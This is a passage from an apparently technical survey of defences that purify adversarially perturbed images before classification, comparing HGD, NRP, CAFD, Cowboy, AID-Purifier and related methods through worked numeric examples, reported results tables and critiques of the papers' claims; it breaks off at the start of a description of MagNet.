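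### More noise than the attacker added

Liao and colleagues found that the logit-guided denoiser, unlike the pixel-guided one, increased the total pixel noise relative to the clean originals. They also repeated their plot of the subtracted perturbation against the added one. The fitted line now had a slope above 1 instead of below it, and the points were scattered widely around the line.

A slope above 1 has a simple meaning. If the denoiser subtracts kδ plus some scatter n, the error left in the purified image is

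x̂ − x = δ − (kδ + n) = (1 − k)δ − n

If k is below 1, a weakened copy of the attack remains. If k is 1.2, a fifth of the perturbation remains with its sign reversed, which pushes the classifier's score back towards the correct class. The scatter n adds pixel noise in both cases.

Liao and colleagues conclude that HGD removes some of the attack, since the perturbation it subtracts correlates strongly with the one the attack added. They conclude that it also adds a "favorable perturbation" that makes the image easier to classify correctly, and they describe HGD as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

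They also tested how much the slope matters by doubling the pixel-guided denoiser's perturbation estimate, which brought its slope close to 1. At ε = 16, accuracy under attacks that used Inception v3 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, about two thirds of the way to the logit-guided denoiser's 69.2%. At ε = 4, it rose from 20.0% to 40.7%, less than two fifths of the way to the logit-guided denoiser's 75.2%. Removing too little of the perturbation therefore explains a large part of the pixel-guided denoiser's lower accuracy. The rest of the gap must come from which parts of the perturbation each denoiser removes and what it adds, but this experiment can't separate the two.

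With the three-pixel classifier, a picture can get noisier and easier to classify at once. The attacked cat is (0.40, 0.50, 0.50), and its pixel differences from the clean cat add up to 0.30. Brightening only the first pixel gives (0.70, 0.50, 0.50), which scores 1.40 − 1.50 + 0.50 = 0.40, the same as the clean cat. The logit loss is now zero, but the pixel differences add up to 0.40. The attacker's changes to the second and third pixels remain, and overcorrecting the first pixel cancels their effect on the score.

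Inception v3 leaves far more room for such noise. Its input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values and its output about 1,000 logits, so for any photograph it has more than 267,000 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the logits the same. The logit loss does not penalise noise in those directions, which explains why HGD can add noise but not why it adds so much.

### Does this count as purification?

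HGD fails at the first of the three aims, recovering the clean pixels, since its outputs are further from the clean images than its inputs were. It is not trained to produce a plausible picture, because none of the three losses measures whether x̂ looks like a photograph. It does restore the correct label well, at least against oblivious attacks. HGD therefore meets Lin and colleagues' condition that the classifier's answer after purification should match its answer for the clean image, but not the definition in *DBLP*, which also requires the output to be close to the clean image.

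The correct label is weak evidence that an image is clean, because small perturbations can produce correct labels as easily as wrong ones. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with mostly wrong labels, and it classified only 9.8% of clean test images correctly. After they perturbed the test images by at most 8/255 to favour the true labels, it scored 100%. They used the true labels to compute these perturbations, whereas HGD has no label at test time and has to work out from the attacked image which way to change it.

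This also separates HGD from a defence that only adds favourable perturbations. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) puts a layer in front of the classifier that changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. The layer needs no training and makes successful attacks on the combined system harder to find. But if an attack computed on the bare classifier already fools it, the layer pushes the image further towards the wrong class. HGD can move such an image back across the decision boundary, so it must recover some information about the original picture, even though it doesn't produce clean pixels.

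### Other classifiers and human viewers

A perturbation that helps one classifier may not help another, or may harm it. Suppose a second three-pixel classifier computes x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃. It scores the clean cat at 0.50, the attacked one at −0.10 and the purified picture (0.70, 0.50, 0.50) at 0.20, so purification restores the label for this classifier too. A third classifier computes −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ and scores the same pictures at 0.70, 0.10 and −0.20, so it labels the cat correctly until the attacked picture is purified.

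Real classifiers seem to be more like the second case. Liao and colleagues took a denoiser trained with Inception v3 and put it in front of a ResNet, which has a different architecture. Under attacks that used Inception v3 at ε = 16, the denoiser raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% it reached with a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.5% to 77.4%, while the ResNet's own denoiser lowered it by only 0.1 points. The ResNet was easier to protect than Inception v3, because the attacks had hurt it less.

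In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained a second logit-guided denoiser with the adversarially trained Inception v3 and averaged the two classifiers' logits. On the ε = 4 attacks that used Inception v3, accuracy was 77.4% when each denoiser fed only its own classifier. It fell to 69.9% when both denoisers fed both classifiers, lower than the 75.6% they got by using only the first denoiser for both. On attacks computed on Inception v4, the same mixing lowered accuracy by less than a point. Training probably did little to make the second denoiser remove perturbations designed for the ordinary classifier, because the adversarially trained one is much less sensitive to them. A representation loss trains a denoiser to remove the perturbations that affect its guiding classifier, and the rest may still fool a more fragile classifier.

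*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trade-off in a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, it provably stays the same for every perturbation within a certain L2 distance. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, which no attacker has designed. Even so, denoisers trained on the classifier's output gave better guarantees than those trained on squared pixel error. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 0.25, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label was 7% with no denoiser and 56% with the best one. When Salman and colleagues treated the target classifier as inaccessible and used substitute classifiers for training, the share was still 45%.

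The guided denoisers produced worse-looking images. In one example, their output for a heavily noised photograph of an elephant had what Salman and colleagues call "strange artifacts", which were absent from the pixel-trained denoiser's output. This doesn't matter if only a classifier will receive the image. If a person also has to look at it, for instance to check a doubtful label, it may well be better to show the attacked image than the denoised one, since the attacker had to keep the changes small.

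## How are representation losses combined with GAN training?

HGD's representation loss did not require purified images to look like photographs, and its training images came from a few variants of FGSM. Two later purifiers try to improve on both points. They keep a representation loss, add a discriminator that compares purified images with clean ones, and train on attacks that maximise the same distance between representations that the loss minimises. The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) of Naseer and colleagues takes its representations from a general-purpose network, while the class activation feature denoiser (CAFD) takes them from the target classifier.

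### An attack that needs no label

FGSM raises the classification loss, so it needs a label and a classifier for the task. The self-supervised perturbation (SSP) that Naseer and colleagues use to train NRP instead raises the feature distortion,

Δ(x, x′) = d(F(x), F(x′))

where F gives the activations at one layer of a fixed, pretrained network, x′ is the attacked image and d is a distance. The attack adds random noise to the clean image x to get a starting x′. It then takes small, clipped steps as PGD does, but follows the gradient of Δ instead of the classification loss. The random start matters because at x′ = x the distortion is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient gives no direction to move in.

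Naseer and colleagues expected that large feature distortion would make an attack transfer well between networks. They compared iterated FGSM with a variant that adds momentum, computing both on Inception v3 and testing them on Inception v4. As the number of steps grew, plain iterated FGSM distorted features less and succeeded less often on Inception v4, while the momentum version kept its distortion. A comparison of two attacks is weak evidence for a general rule, but SSP did transfer well. SSP attacks computed on VGG-16 at ε = 16 cut Inception v3's accuracy from 95.3% to 5.3%. The best competing attack, DIM, which randomly varies the image at each step, cut it to 14.7%.

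On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, DIM was the stronger attack, leaving 53.7% accuracy compared with 58.0% for SSP. But the correct label stayed among the classifier's top five predictions for 79.5% of the DIM images and only 75.0% of the SSP images. Naseer and colleagues conclude that attacks on the classification loss tend to push an image into a neighbouring class, while SSP pushes it further from the original.

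SSP also works on networks that do more than classify images. It lowered the average precision of RetinaNet, which locates and labels objects in an image, from 53.78% to 5.16%.

### Choosing the layer

NRP takes its features from VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, at the third convolutional layer of the third block. Naseer and colleagues chose this layer by testing how well SSP transferred from different layers of VGG-16 and from two other networks. They think earlier layers respond to features that are too simple and later ones to features too specific to the ImageNet labels. Using several layers at once added computation without making the attack notably more successful.

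This layer is the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, so it retains much more of the picture than the last convolutional layer, which the feature-guided HGD used. For a 128 × 128 crop, it outputs 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 numbers, compared with the crop's 49,152 pixel values.

It is less clear why VGG works so well. An earlier suggestion is that VGG's first layers may be about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. Consistent with this, Naseer and colleagues report in their supplement that SSP transferred better from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training than from one without it.

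### Three losses

With g for the purifier and D for the discriminator's raw score, NRP's purifier minimises

1 × (feature loss) + 0.01 × (pixel loss) + 0.005 × (adversarial loss)

feature loss = mean of |F(g(x′)) − F(x)|

pixel loss = ‖g(x′) − x‖₂

adversarial loss = −log σ(D(g(x′)) − D(x))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The feature loss trains the purifier to undo what SSP did. The pixel loss encourages smooth images, and the adversarial loss restores the texture that smoothing removes. The weights alone don't show how much each term matters, because the terms are on different scales.

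The adversarial loss, unlike APE-GAN's, compares two scores. Suppose the discriminator gives a clean image a raw score of 3 and its purified version −1. The gap is −4 and the loss is 4.02. If both get 3 or both get −1, the loss is 0.69, because it depends only on the gap. A GAN with this kind of loss is called relativistic. Naseer and colleagues call theirs a relativistic *average* GAN, which compares each score with the average score of the opposite group, but the formula they print has no average.

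Naseer and colleagues trained their purifier on 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, without using the labels. Training took 28 hours on four graphics cards. By comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 they cite took 52 hours on 128 cards and used 1.3 million labelled photographs. The purifier needed about a sixtieth of the card-hours, and it does not need to be retrained for a new classifier.

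### NRP on ImageNet

In the main test, Naseer and colleagues put each purifier in front of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. They computed attacks at ε = 16 on four other networks, without taking the purifier into account, and transferred them to the defended one. The table gives the percentage of attacks computed on all four networks together that succeeded, so lower is better for the defence.

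| Defence | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | DIM | Translation-invariant DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 13.8 | 32.8 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| APE-GAN | 32.0 | 44.6 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| HGD | 4.9 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| NRP | 3.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 31.9 |

Translation-invariant attacks optimise the perturbation over shifted copies of the image, which makes the perturbation smoother and helps it transfer. HGD does almost as well as NRP against FGSM, and slightly better when the attacker computes FGSM on Inception v3 or v4 alone. HGD falls far behind NRP as the attacks become less like those it was trained on.

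The abstract reports a drop from 82.6% to 31.9% "in comparison to previous state-of-the-art". The 82.6% is HGD's figure, but APE-GAN had a lower one, 74.5%, so the improvement over the best earlier purifier is about 43 points instead of 51, which is still large.

The classifier was already fairly robust without a purifier. When the attacker used a single ResNet-152, translation-invariant DIM succeeded 47.7% of the time with no purifier, 17.8% with NRP and 53.8% with APE-GAN. If the test settings match, APE-GAN made the attack more successful. *AdvFilter* (2021), which describes another denoiser, reports that denoising and adversarial training can benefit each other, so NRP's results may partly reflect its combination with a robust classifier. They are weaker evidence of how well NRP would protect an ordinary classifier.

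Because NRP's losses contain no classification term, the same trained purifier can also protect object detectors. Naseer and colleagues tested this with an attack that produces perturbations with a trained generator. At ε = 16, the generator trained on paintings reduced the Inception-ResNet's accuracy to 23.7%, and NRP restored it to 94.1%. For the detector Mask-RCNN, the generator trained on ImageNet reduced average precision from 59.9% to 8.1%, and NRP restored it to 50.3%.

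Purifying clean images lowered the Inception-ResNet's accuracy from 97.8% to 95.6% and Mask-RCNN's average precision from 59.9% to 54.4%. In the supplement, a ResNet-152's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs dropped from 78.31% to about 73.5%, though a random change to the images before purification may account for some of that loss. Naseer and colleagues write there that their approach does not degrade performance on clean samples, which doesn't fit these numbers. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 lost more accuracy on clean images, scoring 65.3%.

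### Weighting features by the class they support

In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues took features from the classifier itself and weighted them by their importance for the predicted class. Zhou, the lead researcher, also worked on attack-invariant features.

The last convolutional layer of a classifier outputs K maps, f¹ to fᴷ, each showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. Each class has one weight per map. If c is the class the network predicts for image x, the class activation features are the products

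φᵏ = wᵏ · fᵏ, for k = 1 to K

where wᵏ is the weight of map k for class c. Adding up the K products gives a class activation map, which shows the parts of the picture that support the predicted label. Wu, Sang and colleagues, in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, had observed that successful attacks leave these maps "deviated and scattered".

For example, a network might have two maps of one number each, with weights (3, 0.1) for the class "cat" and (0.5, 1) for "dog". A clean photograph produces the activations (2, 5), so the cat score is 6.5 and the dog score is 6.0. The predicted class is "cat", and the class activation features are (6, 0.5). An attack changes the activations to (1, 7), which lowers the cat score to 3.7 and raises the dog score to 7.5. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations is only 2.2, but the distance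 between the class activation features is 8.5, because the predicted class is now "dog" and its weights give (0.5, 7).

### Maximise, then minimise

CAFD's training has the same two stages as NRP's. First, an attack called CAFA repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases the distance between the class activation features of the attacked and clean images, keeping the total change within ε = 8/255. The denoiser then learns to reduce that distance. Neither stage uses correct labels, because the weights for the class activation features come from the predicted class.

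The published algorithm starts the attack from the clean image. The distance is zero there, so the gradient gives no direction, and a working version needs something like SSP's random start.

Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure as a "max-min formula", and both research groups compare their methods to adversarial training. The methods only partly resemble it, because SSP and CAFA attack a fixed network rather than the purifier being trained. The released code, *The implementation of Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, generates all the attacked images before denoiser training begins. So neither purifier trains on attacks against its own weaknesses, which would require attacking the purifier and classifier together.

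Zhou and colleagues tried two versions of the feature loss:

combined: ‖F(x)·W(x) − F(x̂)·W(x̂)‖

separate: ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖ + ‖W(x) − W(x̂)‖

where x̂ is the denoised image, F lists the activations and W lists the weights for whichever class the network predicts. The separate version had a lower error rate on every attack they tested on the two datasets, and it is the one they call CAFD.

The definition of W makes this result surprising. The classifier is fixed, so W(x̂) changes only when the predicted label changes. A slight adjustment to x̂ nearly always leaves the second term of the separate loss unchanged, so that term provides no gradient and only the plain distance between activations trains the denoiser. On that reading, the better of the two losses doesn't use the class weighting to train the denoiser.

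The combined loss may do worse because it can push the activations towards the wrong target. In the two-map example, while the network still predicts "dog" for the denoised image, the activations would have to be (12, 0.5) instead of (2, 5) to match the clean features (6, 0.5) using the weights for "dog".

### Why add a discriminator to a feature loss?

A late layer discards much of a picture's texture, so a denoiser that only has to match its activations can output almost any texture. Zhou and colleagues add an image discriminator to bring back the fine detail. They use a relativistic average GAN, with the averages written out. The discriminator's loss is

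−log σ(D(x) − average of D(x̂)) − log[1 − σ(D(x̂) − average of D(x))]

and the denoiser's adversarial loss exchanges x and x̂. On CIFAR-10, the feature loss has a weight of 1,000 and the adversarial loss 0.005. CAFD has no pixel loss.

Both discriminators receive whole images, whereas the discriminator in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples* is trained to identify the type of attack from encoded features.

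### CAFD on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested CAFD on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with VGG-19 as the classifier. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10. All the attacks target only the classifier.

| Input | Adversarial training | APE-GAN | HGD | CAFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 10.3 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| DDN | 18.1 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
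| PGD | 31.8 | 78.1 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| AutoAttack | 30.6 | 76.7 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| Translation-invariant DIM | 31.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| Spatial transformation | 21.2 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Wasserstein attack | 39.7 | 76.7 | 46.9 | 35.6 |

DDN looks for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. AutoAttack runs several different attacks, and researchers usually treat it as a harder test than PGD. Here it causes slightly fewer errors than PGD for every defence, which can happen when the attacks are computed without the purifier. The spatial attack displaces pixels slightly, and the Wasserstein attack moves brightness between nearby pixels.

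CAFD trained only on CAFA images, so every attack in the table was new to it. The competing defences trained on the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. HGD ties with CAFD on DDN, which is similar to that attack. HGD's error rises to over 45% on PGD and AutoAttack, which change every pixel by up to 8/255, usually much more than a minimal L2 perturbation does. CAFD's training images had the same L∞ limit as those two attacks. The table therefore compares training attacks as much as losses, and a network adversarially trained on PGD would probably also have done better than the adversarially trained network in the table.

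CAFD's advantage is less consistent on SVHN. Its error rate under PGD was 14.6%, compared with 31.3% for adversarial training and 57.4% for HGD. But adversarial training did better under translation-invariant DIM (40.1% against CAFD's 58.6%) and the Wasserstein attack (45.3% against 58.1%). The perturbations from both of these attacks look quite different from CAFA's pixelwise noise. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using a CAFD trained at 8/255 only against attacks below 12/255, because accuracy drops considerably beyond that.

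### Where does the gain come from?

Both research groups removed or replaced parts of their systems, and report the results only as charts.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| NRP without feature loss | Much weaker, did not converge to a meaningful state |
| NRP without pixel loss | Slightly weaker |
| NRP with an ordinary GAN loss | Weaker than with the relativistic loss |
| NRP trained on FGSM images | Weaker than with SSP |
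| NRP trained on Gaussian noise | Ineffective against translation-invariant attacks |
| CAFD without feature loss | Much weaker |
| CAFD without discriminator | Slightly weaker |
| CAFD with pixel loss in place of feature loss | Much less protection |

Two of these experiments make the feature loss look more important than it is. Without it, CAFD's denoiser is trained only against a discriminator, so nothing ties the output to the input image and failure is expected. NRP without its feature loss still has a pixel loss, but Naseer and colleagues chose the pixel loss's small weight for use alongside the feature loss, and that weight may not suit training without it.

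A fairer test replaces CAFD's feature loss with a squared pixel error. The resulting denoiser has a pixel loss and a discriminator, like APE-GAN, and still performs much worse than CAFD. If it was trained on the same CAFA images, as the description of the experiment implies, then stronger training attacks alone are not enough to fix a purifier trained with a pixel loss.

The discriminator contributes little to accuracy in CAFD, and Bai and colleagues found the same for RDP. Its effect in NRP is unknown because Naseer and colleagues compared two kinds of GAN loss but didn't report a version without one. A small effect on accuracy would make sense if the discriminator mainly restores texture for human viewers, but neither group measured whether people find the purified images more realistic.

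The attacks used to make the training images probably matter more than the emphasis on new losses suggests. NRP protects less well when trained only on FGSM images, even with the same losses and architecture as the full system. The evidence from CAFD is less direct. CAFD has the same U-net as HGD, so removing its discriminator leaves a denoiser trained, in effect, on the plain distance between last-layer activations. This is almost the feature-guided HGD that Liao and colleagues designed four years earlier. Yet it does only slightly worse than the full CAFD, which has an error of 12.8% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.9% for the HGD in the table above. If that HGD was the feature-guided one, most of the difference must come from the training images.

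Zhou and colleagues also trained CAFD on PGD and Carlini-Wagner images, and report that training on CAFA generalised better to unseen attacks. Neither research group systematically varied both the loss and the training attack, for example by training pixel-guided, feature-guided and logit-guided denoisers on each of several attacks. Without that experiment, nobody can quantify how much each choice contributes.

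### Borrowed features or the target's own?

The two purifiers differ most in where their features come from.

| | NRP | CAFD |
|---|---|---|
| Feature network | VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | The target classifier |
| Layer | Middle (block 3, layer 3) | Last convolutional layer |
| Labels for purifier training | None | None |
| Pixel loss | Yes | No |
| Tested on other networks | Classifiers, detection and segmentation | Two other classifiers |

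Only the purifier is trained without labels. The networks that supply the features were trained on labelled images, and CAFD needs one already trained on the defender's own task.

Zhou and colleagues moved the denoiser they had trained with VGG-19 to two other classifiers and attacked those classifiers directly. On CIFAR-10, the error under PGD was 12.8% for VGG-19, 18.9% for a ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a Wide-ResNet, while without a denoiser the attack succeeded on every image. Under DDN, the error rates were 9.2%, 9.3% and 7.8%. On SVHN, the error under PGD was 14.6% for VGG-19, 11.0% for the ResNet-50 and 21.3% for the Wide-ResNet. The denoiser transfers, usually with some loss of protection. Zhou and colleagues did not train a denoiser with the ResNet-50's own features, so it is unclear how much of the extra error comes from using VGG-19's features and how much from the ResNet-50 being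 harder to protect.

If a purifier is trained with features from a different network, the feature loss can miss noise that still fools the target classifier. The three-pixel classifier computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and gives the clean cat, (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), a score of 0.40. Suppose the purifier trains with a different network whose only feature is x₃ − x₂. An attacker with ε = 0.25 changes the cat to (0.25, 0.65, 0.35). The purifier restores the second and third pixels but leaves the first alone, and outputs (0.25, 0.40, 0.60). The feature is 0.20, as in the clean picture, so the feature loss is zero. But the target classifier's score is 0.50 − 1.20 + 0.60 = −0.10, so it classifies the picture as a dog.

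If the borrowed network also computed x₁ − x₂, the feature loss would penalise the error, since that feature is 0.10 for the clean cat and −0.15 for the purified one. Matching both features would guarantee the right score, because the target's score is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₂). A rich set of general features can therefore protect many classifiers, which is the argument for using a middle layer of a network trained on varied photographs. NRP's pixel loss would also penalise the uncorrected first pixel, though only lightly.

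Using the target classifier's features makes such omissions less likely, since anything that changes its last-layer activations raises the loss. As with HGD, the purifier may protect other networks less well, and the defender may have to train a new purifier when the classifier changes. CAFD's class weights also assume a network that predicts one class per image. In a preprint, Zhou and colleagues suggest computing the weights from gradients to extend the method to other classifiers and tasks.

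No experiment compares the two sources of features on the same target with everything else held constant. In the closest test, which Liao and colleagues ran with HGD, a ResNet lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when it used Inception v3's denoiser instead of its own. But the attacks were also generated with Inception v3, the network used to train the borrowed denoiser. Attacking the ResNet directly would be a harder test, because the perturbation would follow the directions to which the ResNet is most sensitive, and a purifier guided by another network may have learned to ignore some of them.

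## Can a second network check the purified image?

A second network could in principle accept or reject the purified image, but most of those that researchers have added to purifiers serve other purposes. Some are used only while the purifier trains. Others guide it as it works on an image, or purify the image again afterwards. Networks that reject images, called detectors, usually receive the image before purification, so there is little evidence on how well they would catch a purifier's mistakes.

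### Judging features during training

The discriminators in APE-GAN, NRP and CAFD receive pixels, and a residual perturbation changes pixel values very little. *A Globally-Connected and Trainable Hierarchical Fine-Attention Generative Adversarial Network based Adversarial Defense* (2023), or GCTHFA, instead gives its discriminator feature vectors from a network already trained on another task. GCTHFA's generator uses an attention map, a set of learned weights that links convolutional layers at different depths.

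The toy generator from earlier shows why features might help. All its cats score 0.40 on the three-pixel classifier and all its dogs score −1.10. In the mislabelled picture (0.43, 0.47, 0.53), the third pixel is 0.10 brighter than the first, as in all of the generator's pictures, so a discriminator that checks only this difference would pass it. The picture's score of −0.02 differs from every clean picture's, and a discriminator that received the score could learn to reject it. But if the remaining perturbation moved the score to −1.10, the picture would again be hard to tell from a clean dog.

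GCTHFA uses borrowed features, so it could also miss changes that matter only to the target classifier. It also adversarially trains the classifier after training the purifier, so it is hard to attribute any robustness of the whole system to the discriminator. The abstract lists MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 as test sets but gives no accuracies and does not specify what the attacker knows.

In the attack-invariant purifier of Zhou and colleagues, the encoder instead learns features that hide the type of attack from an extra discriminator. When they trained the purifier on targeted and untargeted PGD, JSMA attacks on an MNIST classifier succeeded 16.75% of the time, compared with 50.62% with HGD as the defence. The attacker knew the classifier but ignored the purifier. Zhou and colleagues treat HGD's figure as the previous best, although the same table lists 19.81% for a classifier trained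 to resist occlusion.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the loss term that hides the attack type, the purifier no longer had an advantage on unfamiliar attacks. Removing the discriminator that evaluates whole images lowered accuracy only slightly, much as it did for CAFD and RDP.

An encoder can hide the type of attack without hiding that there was one. Targeted and untargeted PGD are similar, and if both leave the same trace in the features, the discriminator can't use that trace to tell them apart. Removing the trace then does nothing to improve the encoder's score on this loss, so its removal depends on the pixel loss and the image discriminator.

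### Adding a realism score to the search

Cowboy, which Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) describe in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, uses the discriminator after training too. Like Defense-GAN, it searches for a latent code z whose generated image G(z) is close to the incoming image v. The search minimises

‖G(z) − v‖² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

where D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the generated image is real. The formula comes from multiplying two probabilities as if they were independent. One is a bell curve of variance σ² centred on v, which favours images close to the input, and the other is D. Taking the logarithm and reversing its sign gives the two terms. A large σ puts more weight on realism, and a small one puts more weight on matching the input.

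In the three-pixel world, a sufficiently capable generator could reproduce the attacked cat exactly, with a squared error of zero. The closest picture from the simple generator was a slightly darkened cat with an error of 0.027. Suppose the discriminator gives the attacked picture a probability of 0.1 and the darkened cat 0.6. With σ² = 0.01, their losses are 2.30 and 1.84, so the search picks the darkened cat. With σ² = 0.001, the attacked picture's loss is still 2.30 but the darkened cat's rises to 13.8, so the search picks the attacked picture, which still contains the perturbation. No value of σ helps when the search is choosing between a realistic cat and a realistic dog, because the discriminator scores only realism.

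If GAN training reached its ideal end point, D would output 1/2 for every generated image. The second term would then be constant, and Cowboy would be the same as Defense-GAN. Cowboy's advantage therefore depends on training stopping short of this point, as it does in practice.

Santhanam and Grnarova ran 5,000 search steps per image and attacked only the classifier. The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy.

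| Dataset and attack | No purifier | Defense-GAN | Cowboy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| MNIST, iterated FGSM | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 7 | 48 | 48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, virtual adversarial method | 50 | 32 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 6 | 47 | 53 |
| SVHN, PGD | 13 | 58 | 60 |

Across the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, Cowboy beat Defense-GAN in 18 and tied in two, with an average lead of about five percentage points. The discriminator's score therefore seems to help a little, but it doesn't make up for a search that works badly. On Fashion-MNIST, both purifiers lowered accuracy further under the virtual adversarial method, which perturbs an image in the direction that changes the classifier's probabilities most. The gap on MNIST between 81% under PGD and 15% under iterated FGSM is strange, since the two attacks are nearly the same and both left the undefended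 classifier at 2%. The paper's introduction mentions only the PGD result, and prints it as a rise from "0.02% to 0.81%", although the figures are fractions.

Santhanam and Grnarova also propose using D to detect whether an incoming image has been attacked. Attacked images scored lower than clean ones on all four datasets, but the paper shows this in charts of the scores and gives no detection rates. The simplest threshold they suggest is the average score of a set of adversarial examples. If the scores spread evenly around that average, about half of the attacked images would score above it and pass. The purification procedure also has no final check, so it returns G(z) even if D still gives it a low score when the search ends.

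### Changing the input until it no longer seems attacked

Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, do without a generator. They train only a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is adversarial, the reverse of the usual GAN convention. It receives the activations of two layers of the target classifier, one lower and one higher, after averaging each feature map to a single number. For an image with activations h_low and h_high, its loss is

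−t log D(h_low, h_high) − (1 − t) log(1 − D(h_low, h_high))

where the target t is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. To purify an image v, the procedure looks for an image x′ that minimises

D(h_low(x′), h_high(x′)), with no value of x′ more than ε_pur away from v

It does so by taking small steps against the sign of the gradient and clipping the result after each one. This is essentially PGD with the aim reversed. For SVHN, Hwang and colleagues took ten steps of 3/255 with ε_pur = 12/255.

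The discriminator also has to respond sensibly to weak perturbations, because the image passes through many intermediate stages. Hwang and colleagues therefore compute a PGD perturbation δ, enlarge it by a factor γ, and add a random fraction of the result to the clean image x. For a random u between 0 and 1, the training image is x + (1 − u)γδ and its target is 1 − u. For example, if γ = 2 and u = 0.75, the image contains 0.5δ and the target is 0.25.

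This is close to training on the noise that purification leaves behind, but the targets depend on how much noise remains rather than on how it affects the classifier. If 5% of the perturbation remains, the target is 0.025, so the discriminator learns to rate the image as almost certainly clean. As the linear example showed, that much remaining noise can still change the label.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding AID-Purifier. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy under PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and momentum attacks. These attacks target the classifier alone, with a perturbation limit of 12/255 for SVHN and 8/255 for the other datasets, except Carlini-Wagner, which uses an L2 measure.

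| Dataset and classifier | Clean images | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.19 → 78.33 | 0.01 → 29.10 |
| SVHN, trained on PGD | 67.39 → 89.20 | 22.63 → 49.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.44 → 87.84 | 0.00 → 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD | 88.72 → 88.28 | 51.64 → 52.65 |
| TinyImageNet, trained on PGD | 58.44 → 58.58 | 20.79 → 21.23 |

The gain of 27 points on SVHN is by far the largest for a PGD-trained classifier, but it needs careful interpretation. That classifier mislabelled almost a third of clean images, and AID-Purifier raised its clean accuracy by 22 points. Clean images contain no adversarial perturbations, so the purifier must have been compensating for a weakness in the classifier as well as removing perturbations. On the other two datasets the gain was about a point or less.

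With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, AID-Purifier restored accuracy to 78.36% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 79.55% under DeepFool, but only to 2.15% under PGD. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are fragile attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Hwang and colleagues recommend the method mainly as an addition to adversarially trained classifiers or other purifiers, which fits these results. Purification took about 0.6 seconds per image.

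They also tested an attacker who knows about the discriminator and maximises the classifier's loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss, where λ sets the balance. Purification still raised accuracy in every case they charted. However, this objective does not include the purification steps, so the attacker optimises the image that enters the purifier, not the one the classifier receives. An attack through all ten steps would be a harder test.

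### Purifying a second time

*Chained Dual-Generative Adversarial Network* (Singh, Awasthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the second network as another purifier. The first GAN turns a 256 × 256 attacked image into a clean 64 × 64 one. The second enlarges it back to 256 × 256 and is supposed to remove any remaining perturbation. The small image has a sixteenth as many values as the original, so the first GAN has to discard a lot of detail and the second has to generate some to replace it.

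Singh and colleagues trained the two GANs separately. They trained the second on small versions of the attacked images, not on the first GAN's outputs, so it had no training on the noise that the first one leaves behind. They stopped training each GAN when its outputs looked similar to the originals by eye, which is a poor test for perturbations that people can't see.

The attacked images came from DAmageNet, an existing collection of 50,000 adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, designed to fool many networks without access to any of them. The attacker therefore knew neither the target classifier nor the GANs. Accuracy averaged 33.67% across the tested classifiers, compared with 72.95% on the original images. Singh and colleagues used DAmageNet for both training and testing, so the 33.67% could be too high if the two sets overlap.

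This one test is far from enough to support their claim that the method protects against all attacks. They also suggest that two GANs give a better image than either alone, but they offer this as a theory, not a measured result. The obvious test would be to run the same classifier on each GAN's output, resized if necessary.

### Rejecting an image instead of repairing it

A discriminator that guides training or a search can improve an image, but the classifier still has to label whatever comes out. A detector gives the system the option of refusing to answer. MagNet, by Meng and Chen (2017), combines a detector with a purifier, which they call a reformer. Both use autoencoders trained on clean images to reproduce their input. MagNet is not a GAN, but its design shows clearly where a check can go:

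1. A detector measures how far the incoming image v is from its reconstruction ae(v). If the distance is above a threshold, MagNet rejects the image.
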